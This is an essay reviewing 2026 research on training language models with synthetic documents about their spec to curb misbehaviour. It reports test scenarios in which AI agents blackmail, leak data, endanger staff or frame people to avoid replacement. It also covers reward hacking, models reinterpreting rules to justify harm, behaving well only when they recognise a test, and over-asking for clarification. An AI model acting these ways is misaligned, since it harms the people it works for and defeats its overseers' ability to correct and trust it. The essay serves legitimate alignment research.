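An LTL formula defines exactly which runs satisfy it. Developers can't express most of what they want from a language model this precisely, so they usually teach by example, fine-tuning the model on conversations that show the behavior they want. But a model can match every example and still learn a principle its developers didn't intend. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the model on documents about its spec before fine-tuning it. Their results are impressive, and Anthropic has reported similar ones, but OpenAI found almost no effect outside tests that closely resembled its documents. Differences in the training that followed the documents probably explain much of the disagreement.

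### Why examples are ambiguous

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with cheese. Suppose a developer wants a model to favour affordable things, but only has conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. These fit at least two principles:

| Choice | If the model favours affordable things | If the model favours American things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cream cheese or Brie | Cream cheese | Cream cheese |
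| Cheap imported bicycle or expensive American one | Imported | American |

Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferences in the examples, and both principles fit those preferences perfectly. The model could also learn to like certain cheeses and nothing else. More conversations about cheese wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities, so the model's choice of bicycle depends on what it learned before fine-tuning.

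Model spec midtraining changes what a language model learns before fine-tuning. A model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. Li and colleagues next train the base model on synthetic documents, written by another language model, that discuss the spec and the reasons for it. These include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. They then fine-tune the model on example conversations. The prompt at test time does not include the spec, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

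### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, explained by affordability in one and by pro-American values in the other. For each spec, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about it, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. According to The Decoder, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and mentioning the two side by side wasn't enough.

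An obvious objection is that documents in favour of affordability could make a model favour affordable things without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues included copies that got the documents but no cheese conversations, and these showed the value less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, use a stricter measure. If $T$ is how often a model favours the value, they calculate

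$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model picks the affordable item 50% of the time without training on either the documents or the cheese conversations, 55% with the conversations alone, 65% with the documents alone, and 80% with both. Adding the separate gains of 5 and 15 points would give 70%. The remaining 10 points are evidence that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations.

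Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both values, giving twelve such figures. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. For Llama, the model in the original experiment, the figure was 16 points for pro-American values, with no effect for affordability. In three models, the documents about America worked better without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and trained each version only once, so their figures are rough. Still, the effect seems much less dependable than the original experiment suggests.

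### An office agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes as an agent to protect itself or its goals. In the test scenarios, the model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. The model then has an opportunity to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

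The spec for this experiment covers self-preservation, including how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example consists of one user message and an assistant reply that follows the spec. The strongest comparison method adds the assistant's reasoning about the spec to the examples but doesn't train the model on documents. The table gives the percentage of test runs with misaligned actions.

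| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5 | 7 |

Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got similar results, with 3% and 11% in the last row. Neither documents nor examples alone came close to these results. Documents followed by examples *without* reasoning also beat examples with reasoning on both models.

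The test differs a lot from the training conversations. In the test, the agent works through many messages and uses tools, nobody points out the opportunity to misbehave, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. But the documents discuss self-preservation at length, and that is what the scenarios test. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can apply a principle it was taught in an unfamiliar kind of situation, but they don't show that it would follow a principle missing from the documents.

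The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents throughout and varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same score. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer examples without reasoning, or 10 times fewer with it. These ratios don't count the compute used to train on the documents. With the largest numbers of reasoning examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them, and almost never took misaligned actions in either case. It is unclear whether the documents had stopped helping or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

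### Bare rules, explained rules and subrules

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. Developers have mostly argued about the right mixture on philosophical grounds, but midtraining lets them compare specs by experiment.

Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first only states the rules, the second explains the values behind each rule, and the third divides each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs are equally long, and the researchers trained one model for each spec on the same amount of text. Adding either explanations or subrules reduced misaligned actions compared with the rules alone.

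They also counted how often a model reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. The Decoder gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that one of its rules is supposed to prevent. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This result makes sense because an explanation can rule out a reading that the wording allows, but the test covered only five rules and one kind of misbehaviour.

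Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little difference between bare rules, rules justified only by being part of the constitution, and rules grounded in a value. When reinforcement learning rewarded breaking the rules, the models learned to break them under all three versions. Their explanations of the rules differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but explaining a rule evidently doesn't always make it stronger.

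### Anthropic's experiments with Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced agentic misalignment in its Claude models. In test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

They first trained it on about 10,000 invented scenarios that resembled the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses using extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to take ethical uncertainty seriously, and removed the instructions before training. These responses included more reasoning about why the harmful action was wrong. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

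Training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. The best overall result on that assessment came from a different data set, made up of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of this data, compared with 85 million for the larger set of invented scenarios, also brought the rate on the original test to about 1%. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution better, the rate was 19%.

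Production models provide weaker evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the invented scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic documents. They suspected that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the research scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that follow it. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Neither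 the constitution nor the stories deal specifically with the test scenarios, so this comes closer than Li and colleagues' experiment to testing an unstated rule. However, the constitution asks for ethical behaviour in general, which does cover blackmail.

In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating.

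### The follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported applying these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of desirable traits and generated documents about a world in which Gemini has them. It also generated conversations in which an assistant shows the traits without mentioning the list.

Four tests differed from this training. In the first, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to confirm delusions. In the second, an agent is under pressure to break constraints to meet a performance target. The third is the agentic misalignment test. In the fourth, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a trait. Fine-tuning on conversations helped on all four, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. Training on the documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations.

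Early versions of the model trained on the documents could list the traits when asked about good principles, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Other versions lost basic abilities, which can make a safety test misleading. A model that can no longer use its email tool can't leak confidential files with it, so it appears to refuse.

The team also found that individually reasonable examples can teach a bad rule. To teach appropriate initiative, it generated conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is vague. After training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" According to the team, if nearly all the data has the form "if X, then Y", the model can fit it by always doing Y. The sepsis predictor that predicted the same outcome for almost every patient may have failed in a similar way.

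### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests a different kind of document, taken from the earlier *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Each document describes an AI facing a choice in a fictional scenario. The AI chooses well in half of the documents and badly in the rest. Tice and colleagues added documents with good choices to the pretraining of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions about the same scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. After the same chat training, the share was 9% for the model with the documents and 34% for the model without them. Their later training didn't include reinforcement learning for reasoning, and none of their tests involved agents.

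OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents with good choices (about 340 million tokens). A second copy got the same number of documents with bad choices, and a third got none. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

The copy with bad choices acts as a control for the content of the documents, like the false rule in the hospital example.

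| Tests, from nearest to the documents to furthest | Good choices compared with bad choices | Compared with no documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents | Good clearly better | Good better, bad worse |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook | Good better, by less | Good better, bad worse |
| Chat tests | Similar on all but two | Both the same or better |
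| Agent tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The chat tests covered compliance with OpenAI's spec, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, blackmail and several other kinds of behaviour. The copy with good choices did better on blackmail, but the copy with bad choices did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs affecting people's wellbeing. The agent tests included checks for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

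Models trained on either kind of document did clearly better on blackmail and on the trade-offs than models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the topic more prominent for the model, whatever the AIs in the documents choose. Tice and colleagues had similarly found that, after chat training, their model with added documents about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned than the model without them. Researchers who only compared documents showing good choices with no documents could easily credit the good choices with an effect that bad choices also produce.

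### Why the results differ

An obvious difference is that Li and colleagues' documents discuss the model's own spec and give reasons for its rules, whereas OpenAI's describe what fictional AIs do. Stories helped in Anthropic's experiments, so fiction alone can't be the problem. But Anthropic's stories followed a single constitution and often narrated a character's inner reasoning, and Anthropic mixed them with documents about the constitution itself. This may have given the model a more consistent picture of how it should behave.

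The later training probably matters more. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the behaviour they wanted, and found that documents alone did much less. OpenAI's copies never got such examples, so its experiment is closer to Li and colleagues' documents-only condition than to their best result. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but if documents mainly help a model learn from examples, this also removes most of their benefit. Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19% is harder to explain this way, because only a small set of generic conversations followed the documents.

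Later training on unrelated data can also weaken the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on either documents or conversations that encourage compassion for animals. The document version scored 77% on their test and the conversation version 40%, though the document version had trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After training on 5,000 unrelated conversations, both scored about 52%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the documents' effect lasts longer if a base model is trained on them before any chat training, as in Tice and colleagues' work. Li and colleagues usually use this order too, but they said in the LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that their agent tests used models that already had chat training. The documents still helped in those tests, but the later training supported the spec, so this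 doesn't settle whether the order matters.

Reinforcement learning may especially weaken what a model learns from the documents. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, training on documents raised rule-following by 34 points when followed by fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Unlike Li and colleagues' models, OpenAI's copies went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

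The models and tests also differ. All three of OpenAI's copies scored much higher on the multiple-choice questions than Tice and colleagues' models did, so they had less room to improve. Li and colleagues measured only one kind of misbehaviour, and good documents did help on the most similar OpenAI test, which was about blackmail. The tests where OpenAI found no effect mostly covered behaviour that Li and colleagues didn't measure.

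A developer could separate these explanations by training four versions of the same model. Two would learn from spec documents and two from fictional scenarios, and one version in each pair would also be trained on examples of good behaviour. All four would then go through the same reasoning training. If only the versions with examples kept their improvement, the missing examples would explain OpenAI's result.

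### Rules that appear only in the documents

Developers can't demonstrate every rule in every situation, so they want documents to teach the rules their examples leave out. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. A seven-clause charter determines the right crew. For example, a crew that has already completed three voyages in a week doesn't qualify. The documents covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five.

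The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the two clauses that fine-tuning did not demonstrate, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rate from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. Documents can therefore teach a rule that fine-tuning never demonstrates, but not reliably. Because only two clauses were held out, it's hard to say how large the effect would be for other rules.

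In another experiment, the documents described an invented programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules. After training on these documents and general chat data, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the rules in 75% of the problems designed to test them, compared with less than 1% for a version not trained on the documents. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples, nearly all of which demonstrated the other four rules. Its use of the first four fell to 50%, and a smaller Gemma model's use of them fell from 48% to 9%. The models may have used these rules less because they had learned to write programs like the examples.

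Examples that contradict the documents weaken their effect far more. In the trading world, Baines and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the charter's choice was always the cheapest crew. When the charter later favoured a more expensive crew, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice lowered this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking a model about its rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them.

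The office-agent test was less sensitive. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a version trained without the documents. At 20% contradictory examples, the documents no longer kept the rate below that of the original model. When a rule is absent from historical data, past records may contradict it in far more than 2% of cases. A hospital that trained a language model on documents about its seven-day rule, and then on its old records, should expect the model to follow the records.

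Rewards can have the same effect as contradictory examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to limit the harm from reward hacking with about 56,000 documents that present hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not stop misalignment from spreading to other behaviour once the model had learned to hack.

### Whether models recognise the tests

Some of the gains could come from models getting better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of the scenarios it takes for real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios as tests, it misbehaves in $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 5 = 49\%$ of them overall. If training raises recognition to 90%, the rate falls to 10.5%, even though the model would behave no better in a real office.

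Documents about AI safety could plausibly teach a model to recognise tests, because they describe similar scenarios. One of OpenAI's documents, for instance, is a news article about researchers studying how an AI monitor responds to a security flaw. OpenAI says it did not control for test recognition. This explanation would fit the finding that good and bad documents both improved behaviour on blackmail, since both kinds make such scenarios familiar. OpenAI's suggestion that the documents make alignment more prominent fits the finding equally well.

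Test recognition can't easily explain the cheese experiment, in which two models with identical fine-tuning developed different values, because being better at spotting tests wouldn't push them in different directions. It probably doesn't explain the difference between specs either, since documents about bare rules and documents about explained rules should make the scenarios about equally familiar. It could more plausibly explain the large drops in the office-agent test.

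The safeguards against models recognising a test are partial so far. The Claude models that Kutasov and colleagues used were pretrained before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment scenarios, so they can't have remembered them from pretraining, but a model can still notice that an unfamiliar scenario looks artificial. Recognition might even increase misbehaviour if the model treats the scenario as fiction and plays a villainous AI. Google DeepMind checked at the start of each audit that the conversation seemed realistic, which makes it less likely that recognition explains the gains on that test from fine-tuning.

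Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes using synthetic documents to build a model for studying this. A more direct check would repeat the office-agent test with a version trained on equally many documents about the same scenarios, but with the opposite advice. If that version also misbehaved less, the advice in the spec could not be the reason.
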